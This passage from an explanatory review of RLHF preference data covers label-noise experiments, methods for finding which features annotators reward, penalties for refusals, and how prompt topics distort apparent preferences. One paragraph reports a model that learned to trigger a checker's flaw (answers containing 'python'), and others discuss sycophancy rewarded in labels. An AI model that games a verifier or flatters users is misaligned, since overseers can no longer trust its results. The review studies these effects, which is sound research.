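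Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider annotators whose choices are correlated because they work for the same vendor or on the same schedule. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the labels are as informative as about 48 independent ones. Correlation doesn't change the average shift in their model, but it makes chance patterns harder to rule out. Near an even split, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 independent labels and 7.2 points for 48. An analyst who ignores the correlation could mistake a 5-point lead for strong evidence of a preference when it is well within the range of chance.

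All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$, $\delta(x)$ or the correlation for this proposed effect. The evidence of psychological strain that the paper cites comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. The paper predicts that annotators' preference for validating responses will grow with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires records of individual annotators that AI companies don't publish. The paper also describes a planned pilot study on public models, which would test whether its measures of emotional style work, not whether stress caused the style. The algebra shows only that a shared shift would survive averaging if it existed.

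### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions by deliberately corrupting labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they reached with the original labels. As the formula predicts, their estimated probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased.

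Accuracy can therefore fall only slightly while much of the signal is lost. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in the HH-RLHF training set. For an 86-million-parameter reward model, swapping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. But swapping about 16% was enough to halve the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. For a 2-billion-parameter model, halving the gap took about 33%. The formula predicts 25% when preferences are weak and less when they are strong, so the larger model tolerated more noise than predicted.

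The experiment also shows a limit of the formula, which describes a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data. In practice, random label noise can leave a reward model with a bias even though the noise favours no feature. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model still tended to rank responses by length (rank correlation 0.39). This tendency probably came from the pretrained language model or from chance patterns in the data, and the labels were too noisy to correct it.

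Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of pairs to swap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model disagreed with its original version on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest differences left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model disagreed on 23%. This suggests that errors on close comparisons are especially harmful, but the experiment exaggerates the effect of uncertainty because it reversed every selected label. An annotator who guesses gets only about half of the close comparisons wrong.

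*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them random. The paper reports that safety judgements withstood noise better than reasoning judgements, which would fit the idea that noise affects topics unequally, but the reasoning scores were erratic. They fell from 72.2% to 61.9% as the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half, then returned to 72.4% at three quarters. The reasoning score was still 66.8% when all the labels were random, which means that much of it didn't depend on the labels.

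The same researchers also shifted ratings systematically, which left average accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors are therefore not always harmful. For example, a shift that makes ratings more or less extreme can leave the winner of each comparison unchanged.

Errors that consistently reward one feature can have a large effect even when they are rare. *From Lists to Emojis* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every response with lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in this formatting, with the label always favouring the formatted response. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other pairs for each format, also differing only in that format.

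| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Tests in which the list scored higher | Tests in which bold text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested alone |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs before the additions, so about 100 pairs were enough to make the model favour lists in more than 70% of tests. These percentages show how often the formatted version scored higher, not how much higher. The bias was also unusually easy to learn in this experiment because no other pairs had a list in the rejected response. In an ordinary dataset, such pairs would weaken the effect.

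*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested three types of noise on two tasks and found that they lowered performance by similar amounts at the same noise rate. Below a rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points, but above 40% the loss was 20 to 30 points. This suggests that the type of noise does not always matter more than the amount. But overall performance is a poor test for a bias towards one feature, since a model can begin to overuse lists while its average quality barely changes.

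*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) simulates more realistic annotator habits by flipping 6.56% of the labels in one training set to favour longer responses and 4.17% in another to favour sycophantic ones. However, it tests methods for finding the flipped labels, not how much they damage a reward model.

Experiments outside language modelling also give mixed results. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on preference labels flipped either uniformly at random or in one of eight structured ways. On a running task with 30% of labels wrong, the average return was 473 with uniform flips, but 182 when the flips affected pairs that the reward model could barely tell apart. On a walking task, uniform flips did more harm, with an average return of 363 compared with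 498 for the structured flips. Results varied widely between runs, and the training method included a filter designed for uniform noise. In another reinforcement learning study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), label noise and irrelevant features together greatly reduced performance, and collecting more noisy preferences seemed to reduce it further.

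Gupta and Joshi's review of automatic checkers shows the contrast between random and systematic errors most clearly. In one experiment, a language model trained with the checker's verdict reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the success rate on arithmetic tasks was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model could learn to trigger this error, which is impossible with random errors. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because it gave the model too little advantage over answering correctly.

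## How do analysts find out what a preference dataset rewards?

Analysts describe each preference pair by a limited number of features and estimate how each feature is related to the label. They do this because someone reading through two hundred thousand pairs would probably miss the hundred or so that can train a reward model to favour lists. Their methods differ mainly in where the features come from.

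### Features named in advance

The older approach is to write a list of suspected features, measure them in every pair and regress the label on them. LMArena, for example, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style: the length of the response and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The log-odds that model $A$ beats model $B$ then become

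$$\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4,$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, each $z$ is the difference between the two responses on one measure of style, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that measure. The analysts divided the difference in length by the combined length. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

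Length mattered far more than the other three measures. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But the analysts warned that length can accompany quality. A step-by-step answer to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be better, in which case controlling for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

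Analysts can count headers with a program, but to detect features such as flattery they need a person or a language model to read the responses. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on all 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though more truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

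A feature such as agreement with the user can be so broad that a single estimate of its effect hides differences between kinds of claim and between datasets. Sharma and colleagues' regression held truthfulness constant but gave agreement the same weight whatever the user had said. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is appropriate, but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For invalid claims of this kind, the gap was 23.4 points on LMArena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

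An analyst who suspects such a problem can split the feature up, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Features that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. LMArena's analysts added emojis and emotional tone to their list only after noticing that recent models had become more expressive, as their *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains. Someone would have had to suspect the sustainability penalty in Community Alignment before they could find it this way.

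### Features learned from the responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method designed to find patterns that nobody has suspected. Movva and colleagues applied it to the five sources described earlier and to two others, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture of preference data used for the Tulu 3 models. They tried to leave out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because most labels on those prompts may depend on correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

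Analysts first turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two responses differ and contains useful information, but people can't read it.

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference easier to interpret. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a set of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from them. Training adjusts the network to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, without using the labels. Here there are 32 numbers, called features, and on average about four are non-zero for each pair. Because so few are available at a time, the reconstruction is most accurate if each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs.

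The sign of a feature shows which response has it. Suppose response $a$ is a list of cheap hotels and response $b$ is a paragraph about a luxury resort. A feature for lists would be positive, a feature for luxury would be negative, and a feature for jokes would be zero.

The choice of 32 features is a compromise. On Community Alignment, 24 of the 32 features were distinct and had reliable names, compared with 72 of the 128 in a larger set. The larger set contained more repetition and didn't predict labels any better, but the shorter list misses some of the ways the responses differ.

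To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and asked what distinguished the responses. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate names. They then gave each name to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and asked which response in each of 300 held-out pairs fitted it better. They kept the name for which GPT-5-mini's answers correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even that correlation was not statistically significant.

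On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard compression method that doesn't force most values to be zero, only 4.9 passed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports a similar contrast in 27,734 pairs pooled from three datasets, with 18 interpretable features against 4. A feature's name is still only a rough guide. In Movva and colleagues' tests, the correlation averaged 0.33 over all the features, and they advise analysts to read examples before trusting a name.

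The last step brings in the labels. For each feature separately, the researchers fit

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)}},$$

where $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are estimated from the data. If $\beta$ is positive, responses with the feature tend to win against other responses of similar length.

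The win-rate effect is a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when the other response has more. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses, so the two chances should add up to about 100%. An effect of −31 points therefore corresponds to chances of about 34.5% and 65.5%, not to a drop from 50% to 19%.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

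Movva and colleagues call a feature a *measurable preference* if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an *expressed preference* if it also predicts the label. For example, a preference for comfort that draws on faith isn't measurable when every response is secular.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to hold conversations about values, but the model responses in PRISM differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, and none of the 31 reliably named features concerns refusals. Movva and colleagues think this is because Community Alignment prompted one model for diverse answers, which PRISM didn't do.

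The features and their names don't depend on the labels, so a developer can check what a dataset is able to measure before paying for labels.

Responses in a dataset may differ in a feature that has no effect on which one annotators prefer. In Community Alignment, 14% of pairs differed in whether a response recommended minimalist, budget-friendly choices, but the estimated effect on winning was zero. On LMArena, only 7 of the 22 reliably named features predicted the preference label, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, which may explain part of the difference, because smaller effects reach statistical significance when there are more pairs.

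An expressed preference is also an average over annotators. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points, the largest effect in the dataset. Yet when the researchers let the effect vary by person, they estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture what decides the labels by using them to predict choices and measuring the AUC (area under the curve). If one pair is drawn at random from those that response $a$ won and another from those that response $b$ won, the AUC is the probability that the predictor rates $a$ as more likely to win in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset.

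| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

A few human-readable features predict votes on LMArena almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model uses. An analyst who finds nothing alarming among these features in HH-RLHF therefore has little assurance about what the model will learn.

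Sharma and colleagues' hand-picked features did much better on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, roughly matching a large reward model, though the results aren't directly comparable because the pairs and the measures of success differ. GPT-4 read the whole conversation in that study, and judging a feature such as "more relevant to the query" is close to judging which response is better. That makes such features good predictors, but they reveal less about unexpected patterns in the labels.

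Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they predicted the choices of language models acting as judges. Features from a network trained on those choices reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the sparse autoencoder, but at most 6 of the network's 32 features had reliable names.

Movva and colleagues' second test used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active in each pair. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

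The result is encouraging, but the test is lenient. The language model was instructed to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" would match an annotator who liked a response *because* it discussed AI. Active features also have an advantage over inactive ones, because they describe differences present in the pair, and people explaining a choice naturally mention something in the responses. Inactive features mostly concern things the pair doesn't contain. The test is therefore better evidence that the features describe what annotators noticed than that they describe what made them choose.

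In a third check, three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the strongest features. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding the data.

### Asking a language model for the rules

Analysts can also avoid a fixed list by having a language model guess the reasons for individual choices. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the judgements to the principles.

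One algorithm for finding what a preference dataset rewards shows a language model one labelled pair of responses at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a language model then judges whether each remaining principle favours the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm ranks the principles by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong. By default, it discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs.

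Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it often recovered principles close to the originals. On real data, they found that preferences differ between datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58.0% of the PRISM labels to which it applied but only 40.8% of those on LMArena, where the opposite rule would have done better. They warn that their principles are correlations, and that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

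Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from each method for each dataset. They entered each set of ten into a regression that controlled for length. Of their own 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' features in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

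A method scores higher on these counts when its features are predictive without duplicating one another, which is useful in a list meant for human readers. The counts don't show that 43 features are actual reasons for people's choices. The sparse autoencoder also didn't do better on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had 8 significant features on its own, but in the joint regression Inverse Constitutional AI kept all 8 and the sparse autoencoder kept 4. The two methods also find different kinds of pattern. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce general principles, such as answering with specifics, and it missed both the sustainability penalty and the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena.

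### Refusals on LMArena

Refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. In two other datasets, responses that complied with harmful requests were less likely to win.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate effect | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
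| LMArena | Contains no sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |

Unlike the sustainability penalty, this effect largely holds up when someone reads the examples. In the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, one model typically declined a toxic request and the other produced the content, which visitors almost always chose. The preference for sexual material also persisted when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain it.

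One of the rejected responses was a refusal to write a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. Such fiction is arguably harmless. The 31 points are an average over all pairs in which the feature was active, and those pairs may include some refusals that a careful developer would also rate poorly.

Other research supports the finding. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of responses from the same platform, using a classifier to separate ethical refusals from those due to technical limits or missing information, and found a significant penalty for ethical refusals. In another setting, participants in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied when an AI system said it couldn't answer than when it made something up.

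People's reactions to a refusal also depend on how the model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Giving general information without usable details more than halved negative perceptions compared with a flat refusal, while the user's actual motive made almost no difference. When a pair on LMArena offers only a flat refusal and full compliance, analysts can't tell from the vote whether the visitor would have been content with a partial answer. In Movva and colleagues' terms, that preference is not measurable from the pair.

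The visitors who voted against refusals had usually asked for the content themselves, and there is no reason to think they misreported what they wanted. A developer may still not want a language model to learn this preference, because the model will serve other people and some of the content could harm them. Movva and colleagues therefore treated these labels as misaligned and tested the effect of reversing some of them.

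### Correlations without prompts

Each win-rate effect is a correlation from a regression that controls only for length, so it can include the effects of anything else that tends to accompany the feature. On LMArena, for example, cautious and non-committal wording is associated with a 21-point lower chance of winning, but some of that may be due to refusals, which are often worded cautiously. Entering several features together reduces the problem, and most of the strongest ones remained predictive in the comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI. But this can't correct for qualities that none of the features capture, such as factual accuracy.

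A second limit is that the main method embeds the responses without the prompts, so it estimates one effect for each feature across all topics. By itself, it can't distinguish a preference that holds everywhere from a topic-specific artefact that holds only on the prompts in the dataset.

Movva and colleagues left the prompts out because including them did little to improve predictions. They suggest that a response often reveals what the prompt asked, as when it begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". In a further test, predictors based on the full embeddings had a mean AUC of 0.717 with responses alone and 0.722 with prompts added. Interaction terms, which allow the effect of a response's content to depend on the prompt, raised the mean AUC to 0.726.

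On HH-RLHF, however, the interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. A likely reason is that this dataset mixes ordinary requests for help, where deflecting the question is unhelpful, with attempts to provoke harm, where deflecting may be the better response.

Preferences can reverse on one topic even if using the prompt barely improves a predictor's average accuracy. Suppose exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs advises seeing a doctor, and only 10 of the pairs are about worrying symptoms. Annotators prefer the response with the advice in 70% of those 10 pairs, but in only 20% of the other 990. A predictor that ignores the prompt and always picks the response without the advice is right 792 + 3 = 795 times. One that uses the prompt to pick the response with the advice for worrying symptoms is right 792 + 7 = 799 times, a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

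Analysts can look for such reversals by first grouping prompts with similar content. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, point out that a dataset-wide preference for refusals can't show whether the data reward refusing only dangerous requests or harmless ones too. Their method also uses a sparse autoencoder, but it analyses each group of prompts separately. For each group, it measures how much more strongly, on average, the chosen responses show a feature than the rejected ones, then subtracts the same average for the rest of the dataset.

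The result is relative, so it can be positive even when the feature is associated with losing both within the group and elsewhere. For example, a feature that scores −0.1 within the group and −0.3 elsewhere has a difference of +0.2.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training a language model on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measuring how its responses changed. The predictions accounted for 58% of the variation in these changes when the method grouped pairs by prompt, and 90% when it grouped them by the content of their responses. The prompt-based predictions may be less accurate partly because many of the groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, often too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

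## How can the topics of the prompts create a misleading preference?

A feature can look unpopular across a whole dataset because it appears mostly in answers to questions that have nothing to do with it. The sustainability penalty in Community Alignment may be an example. In 13% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, one response stressed sustainability more than the other. After adjusting for length, that response won only about a third of the time, an effect of −34 points.

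### The sustainability penalty

Movva and colleagues give three examples of such pairs. In one, a user wanted ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event. The chosen response recommended a black tuxedo with a white shirt and bow tie, while the rejected one put sustainability first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner wanted help building a website. The chosen response began with the site's purpose and audience, while the rejected one began with its environmental impact and recommended hosting powered by renewable energy. The third user asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The chosen response pointed to well-being and work–life balance, and the rejected one to environmental concerns, since working from home reduces commuting emissions.

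In the website example, the response discusses the theme instead of giving the help the user wanted. The remote-work example is less clear, because lower emissions are at least a possible answer to the question. The annotator may have rejected that response because its explanation seemed unconvincing, not because it was off topic.

Movva and colleagues attribute the preference to irrelevance. They doubt that the main reason is that the annotators didn't care about the environment, because 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning.

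### Is irrelevance the right explanation?

The argument from politics is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, people in the centre or on the left made up about three quarters of the annotators who gave a left–right position, but just under half of all annotators. Only about a quarter of all annotators called themselves left-leaning. The argument also works only if people's politics predict what they want from a chatbot, and someone who worries about climate change may still want a website tutorial to begin with the website.

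The other themes in the dataset provide better evidence. Most themes unrelated to sustainability also lose, and an objection to sustainability in particular would not explain that.

| What the response stresses | Win-rate effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 points | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 points | 27% |
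| Community or social ties | −20 points | 17% |
| Technology-based solutions | −19 points | 11% |
| Economic or financial framing | −14 points | 7% |
| Well-being, mindfulness and relaxation | −10 points | 14% |
| Luxury and exclusivity | −10 points | 10% |
| Education and learning | −6 points | 9% |
| Arts and creativity | −5 points | 9% |
| Food or cooking | −3 points | 7% |
| Time management | +8 points | 10% |
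| Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 points | 20% |

For community, technology, finance and food, Movva and colleagues' feature describes the *absence* of the theme, so the table reverses the sign. People probably wanted an answer to their question without a theme they hadn't asked for, since it would be strange for the same people to dislike all four subjects. Similarly, responses gained 36 points when they gave concrete, practical suggestions and didn't turn the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique.

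That result also makes the sustainability penalty harder to interpret. A response that turns a question about websites into one about the environment usually gives less practical help, so the −34 points may include a penalty for not answering the question. Directness probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because when Movva and colleagues entered the ten strongest features for this dataset into one regression, all ten remained significant in one analysis and nine in another. But they don't report the size of the sustainability penalty with directness held constant.

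Some of the penalty may reflect annotators' personal taste. Sustainability had the largest penalty of any theme in the table, and its effect was among the five that varied most between annotators. On the log-odds scale, the effect had an estimated mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the researchers' model assumes, about 10% of annotators favoured responses that stressed sustainability. The effect also differed significantly with annotators' politics and country, though the statistical test doesn't show which groups penalised the theme more.

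However, differences between people can come from differences between topics. Annotators wrote many of the prompts in Community Alignment, so someone who often asks about solar panels will probably choose more responses about sustainability than someone who asks about weddings, even if they have the same tastes.

One person's choices may also shift with the subject. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language model responses, reports that the attributes that best matched one annotator's choices between summaries were "creative", "vivid" and "exclamatory" for one prompt, but "humor", "easy" and "old-fashioned" for another. This is only suggestive, because the analysis had just 10 prompts from that person. Community Alignment is better for separating taste from topic, since at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts.

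Reading examples also gives weaker evidence than comparing prompts where sustainability is relevant with prompts where it isn't. The theme loses in all three published examples, so they can't show what happens when a user wants eco-friendly options. Responses that stressed sustainability still won about a third of their comparisons, but Movva and colleagues don't describe the prompts for those wins.

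A direct test would sort the prompts by relevance without looking at the labels, then estimate the penalty separately in each group. The penalty should shrink or reverse on relevant prompts if irrelevance caused it, but persist if annotators disliked the theme itself. No published study appears to have made this comparison for sustainability.

*RMGAP* (2026) uses a similar method to build a benchmark for style. It gives a language model four responses in different styles and has it write a realistic prompt to suit each one, without naming the style. The same method could work for themes. For example, the response about second-hand clothes would suit a user who wants to dress well for a gala without buying anything new. *DSPA* (2026), a method for steering language models, already averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses separately for different kinds of prompt.

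### How a request for diverse values can insert a theme

A language model would not normally discuss renewable energy in response to a beginner's question about websites. It probably did so here because Zhang and colleagues generated the responses using a method they call negatively correlated sampling. Developers usually draw each response independently, so several may be nearly the same. In negatively correlated sampling, including one type of response in a set makes similar responses less likely.

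The researchers told one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write several responses that "represent diverse values". For the first turn of each conversation, it wrote three responses this way, and the researchers added an ordinary short answer as the fourth. For later turns, it wrote all four this way.

The instruction was the same whether or not the prompt had anything to do with values. The basic steps of building a website, for example, are much the same whatever one's values are, so an easy way to satisfy the instruction is to give each response its own theme, such as the environment, community or technology. The instruction also banned opening phrases like "From Y perspective" and required each response to make sense without the others, so an annotator would see a website tutorial that dwelt on renewable energy with no explanation.

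The choice of prompts made such mismatches more likely. Many conversations began with one of 1,146 preset prompts. The researchers used Llama to generate these for everyday uses such as writing, travel, shopping and planning, and told it to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Some of these prompts may call for advice on sustainability, but most practical questions don't.

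The annotators had instructions to rely on their own preferences, values and interests and to ignore what anyone else might want. An annotator who rejected the environmental advice because it didn't help with the website was following those instructions.

The ordinary answer in the first turn may add to the effect. Whenever an annotator chooses it, the themes in the other three responses all lose, which could produce penalties for many unrelated themes. Analysts could check this by comparing first turns with later ones, which had no ordinary answer. The ordinary answer can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen response in the remote-work example seems to have its own theme, well-being.

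Zhang and colleagues had good reasons for using this method. Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that preferences varied widely within each country. The English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of these people, and making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably produce more varied values. Negatively correlated sampling increased the share of sets containing a response that favoured survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, from 30% to 53%. This was in addition to the increase in responses with traditional values described earlier.

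The method also made preferences easier to learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and had an automatic judge choose whichever response was closer to a particular value. They then fine-tuned language models on the choices and measured how often the fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing that value. The win rates were mostly close to 50% with ordinary responses, but rose to around 70–90% with negatively correlated responses. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained towards survival values with reinforcement learning won 88% of comparisons when the training data used negatively correlated responses, compared with 57% and 62% for the two datasets of ordinary responses.

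These experiments show that more varied responses make a known preference easier to learn. They don't test whether the responses suit the prompts, because the judge rewarded the target value even where it was out of place. Human annotators can instead choose the response that best answers the question, and in the data, that choice may look like a rejection of the value.

The sampling method is therefore a plausible cause of the sustainability penalty, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. The earlier comparison of Community Alignment with PRISM fits this explanation, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and models. A stronger test would collect human choices on the same prompts with both types of sampling.

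Going back to ordinary sampling would not necessarily improve the data, because researchers can't measure a preference about sustainability if no response mentions it. Zhang and colleagues describe their prompt as a very simple intervention and suggest exploring other ways to generate diverse responses.

### How an average can hide a reversal

A single average can conceal differences between prompts. Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and exactly one response in each pair stresses sustainability. Sustainability is irrelevant to 900 of the prompts and relevant to the other 100.

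| Prompts | Pairs | Wins for the response with the theme | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme irrelevant | 900 | 126 | 14% |
| Theme relevant | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |

People prefer the theme by more than two to one when it is relevant, but an analyst who saw only the overall win rate of 19.6% would conclude that people strongly dislike it.

As with the advice to see a doctor, the overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. If $s$ is the share of prompts to which the theme is relevant, the rate is

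$$0.14(1-s)+0.70s = 0.14+0.56s.$$

The theme looks popular when $s$ is above about 0.64.

The real penalty in Community Alignment is smaller than the one in this example, but it could hide the same kind of reversal. The win-rate effect would be −34 points if the theme won 33% of comparisons on every type of prompt, or if it won 29% on nine tenths of the prompts and 70% on the rest.

This problem resembles confounding, in which a third variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Confounding can produce Simpson's paradox, where a relationship that holds within every group reverses when an analyst combines the groups. Suppose people rate individual responses out of 100. Responses with a theme could get slightly higher ratings on both recipes and tax law, but a lower average rating across the two topics combined.

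| | Average rating with the theme | Average rating without the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 82 | 80 |
| Tax law | 52 | 50 |
| All responses | 55 | 77 |

The overall averages reverse the order because 90% of the responses with the theme are about tax law, where all ratings are low, while 90% of those without it are about recipes. The topic is a confounder because it affects both how often the theme appears and how high the ratings are.

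In the sustainability example, the theme has a win rate of 14% on one group of prompts and 70% on the other. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, meaning that the size or direction of an effect depends on a third variable. The overall win rate is a weighted average of the two. This is not a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because the two groups have no shared direction that could reverse when they are combined.

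A theme that raises a response's chance of winning can appear to lower it in preference data if the theme tends to accompany another feature, such as failing to answer the question. Suppose that when both responses answer equally well, one that stresses sustainability wins 55% of the time, compared with 50% without the theme. When it answers less well than the other response, it wins 25% of the time, compared with 20% without the theme. The theme adds 5 points in both situations. But if 80% of the responses with the theme answer less well, they win only 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 25% = 31% overall, which makes the theme look like a serious disadvantage.

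### Other features that depend on a topic

Several other features that Movva and colleagues found concern particular subjects. Their causes are less well documented than the cause of the sustainability penalty, and some effects have no published explanation.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate effect | Share of pairs | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information in answer to a prompt about abortion | +11 points | 4% | Fairly clear: people wanted an answer |
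| PRISM | Lacks substantive information on Israel–Palestine | −18 points | 2% | Fairly clear: people wanted an answer |
| HH-RLHF | Mentions children | +8 points | 6% | Unknown |
| HH-RLHF | Refers to robots, aliens or being human | −10 points | 6% | Unknown |
| Reddit | Mentions costs or finances | +5 points | 10% | Unknown |
| Reddit | Recommends books or resources | +6 points | 7% | Unknown |

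PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects, so it makes sense that some features concern abortion and Israel–Palestine. Across the whole dataset, responses gained 44 points when they gave an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, so the effects of these features don't mean that people like reading about abortion. An analyst could take this general preference for informative answers as a preference about one topic, which is the opposite of the mistake about sustainability.

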